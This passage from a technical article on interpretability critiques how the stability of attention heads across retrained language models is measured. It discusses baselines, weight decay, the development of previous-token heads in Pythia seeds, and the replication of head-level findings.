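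4. Average the best-match similarity over all the other refits.

If $A_h^m(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in refit $m$ on prompt $p$, and there are $N$ refits and a set $P$ of prompts, the stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_h^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\big)$$

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models.

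When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, scores rose slightly because each head had more candidates. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads spread more into neighbouring layers.

The method allows several heads in the anchor to match the same head in another refit. If the anchor has three identical previous-token heads and another refit has only one, all three match it perfectly. A high stability score therefore means that a similar pattern exists in the other refits, but those refits may not contain the same collection of heads.

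### What unrelated heads would score

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, and Bali and colleagues don't report such a baseline. It could be high. Attention weights are never negative, and a head in these models can't attend to later tokens, so any two patterns have something in common. Suppose two heads both put 80% of their attention on the first token and the other 20% in completely different places. For each token late enough in the text to allow this, the similarity is

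$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

even though the heads differ in everything except their attention to the first token.

Taking the best match among several heads raises the baseline further. In a hypothetical case where similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of eight independent candidates would average 0.71, and the best of 16 would average 0.76. A best-match score of 0.70 therefore need not indicate any real correspondence.

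The baseline probably also varies between layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same layer resemble each other most in the early and late layers and least in the middle. When all the heads in a layer are similar, almost any of them is a good match. Suppose unrelated heads would score 0.90 in an early layer and 0.40 in a middle one, while the measured stabilities are 0.95 and 0.70. Each stability is then halfway between its baseline and a perfect score of 1, so the middle layer no longer looks less stable. A fairer test would subtract a separate baseline for each layer, such as the best match between a head and the other heads in its layer of the anchor.

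Prompt length has a similar effect. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But unrelated patterns can also become less similar on longer texts. For a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, the similarity on $n$ tokens is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n\right)}$$

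This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although neither head has changed.

### The effect of weight decay

Bali and colleagues trained each architecture with two optimisers, Adam without weight decay and AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and without it the two optimisers are the same. Stability improved clearly with weight decay in the deeper models and in all the models without MLPs, but only slightly in two- and four-layer models with MLPs. Weight decay hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

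For models with up to eight layers, the comparison isolates the effect of weight decay. For GPT-2 small, the learning rate also differed (0.0001 with weight decay and 0.00005 without), so weight decay may not explain the whole improvement.

Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by limiting the growth of weights. In support, they report that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. Their table gives one correlation for each of the 26 configurations, but the eight for two-layer models can only be 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. The other 18 are more persuasive because they are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96.

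Part of the improvement could come from how similarity is measured. Smaller query weights spread attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns look more alike. If training reduced every query weight and bias to zero, every head would attend evenly to all available tokens and have a perfect stability score. The models still predicted text well, so nothing this extreme happened, but the similarity between unrelated heads could have risen along with the stability score. Measuring that similarity for each optimiser would show whether it did.

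### Similar patterns and similar functions

Two heads can have identical attention patterns and still write different information, because the pattern doesn't depend on $W_V$ or $W_O$. Heads with different patterns can also write similar information. In IOI, for example, duplicate-token heads and induction heads attend to different tokens, but both signal that a name has occurred before. If one refit relied mainly on duplicate-token heads and another on induction heads, the two models might solve the task with different attention patterns but pass on much the same information.

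The general prompts are also a limitation, because a head that matters for IOI may do nothing distinctive on a recipe or a customer-support chat. Bali and colleagues didn't select heads for any particular behaviour, so their results don't show whether every refit has its own name movers.

The paper compared each head's stability with the effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of zeroing that head. The correlations between the two across heads within each layer tended to become more negative in later layers, and the paper concludes that unstable heads matter more there. However, it describes the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and many come from layers with only eight heads, where a correlation needs to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

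The paper also reports that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. It measured the residual stream's stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. Since this score and the attention score have different scales and baselines, a higher value for the residual stream is weak evidence that it is more stable.

### When and where previous-token heads develop

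Trott proposes five ways that heads in different models might correspond. They might perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in similar ways, or have weights or activations with similar geometry. A finding can carry over to other models in some of these ways but not others.

One study used previous-token attention to examine the development and position of attention heads. It used nine pretraining seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, it ran each model on sentences from ten stories and computed every head's previous-token score.

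In nearly all the models, the highest score of any head began to rise between about 500 and 2,000 training steps, typically after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, the score tended to start rising earlier, climb faster and reach a higher peak.

Consistency is easier to achieve with this statistic, though. It measures only the best head at each point in training, so it would be the same for a model with one strong previous-token head and a model with ten. A shared rise from low to high values also explains much of the variance, even if the seeds differ in detail.

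The positions of the heads varied considerably more, especially between model sizes. The positional results also depended on how the score was defined. When Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, the positional results changed qualitatively, but the developmental results did not.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies heads that may help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" indicates that the lamb is food. In the main release of Pythia-14M, head 2 in layer 3 gave the clarifying word 76% of its attention on average, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. Its attention to these words rose during training at about the same time as the model got better at separating the meanings.

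The clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous word, so an ordinary previous-token head would also score well. When Rivière and Trott changed the position or part of speech of the clarifying word, the candidate heads in the 14M model were only partly robust, but ablating them impaired the model's ability to separate the meanings. They reproduced the developmental analysis in all of the 14M model's seeds, which is evidence that the timing recurs across seeds. To show that the causal role also recurs, they would need to find and ablate the corresponding heads in each seed.

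Researchers can avoid matching heads across models by repeating the full selection in each model and comparing what the selected sets do. Dahiya and Blondin did this with the official Pythia model with 160 million parameters and a separately trained version. The procedure found heads that favour the repeated name in both models, but the selected set clearly stood out from its matched controls only in the official one.
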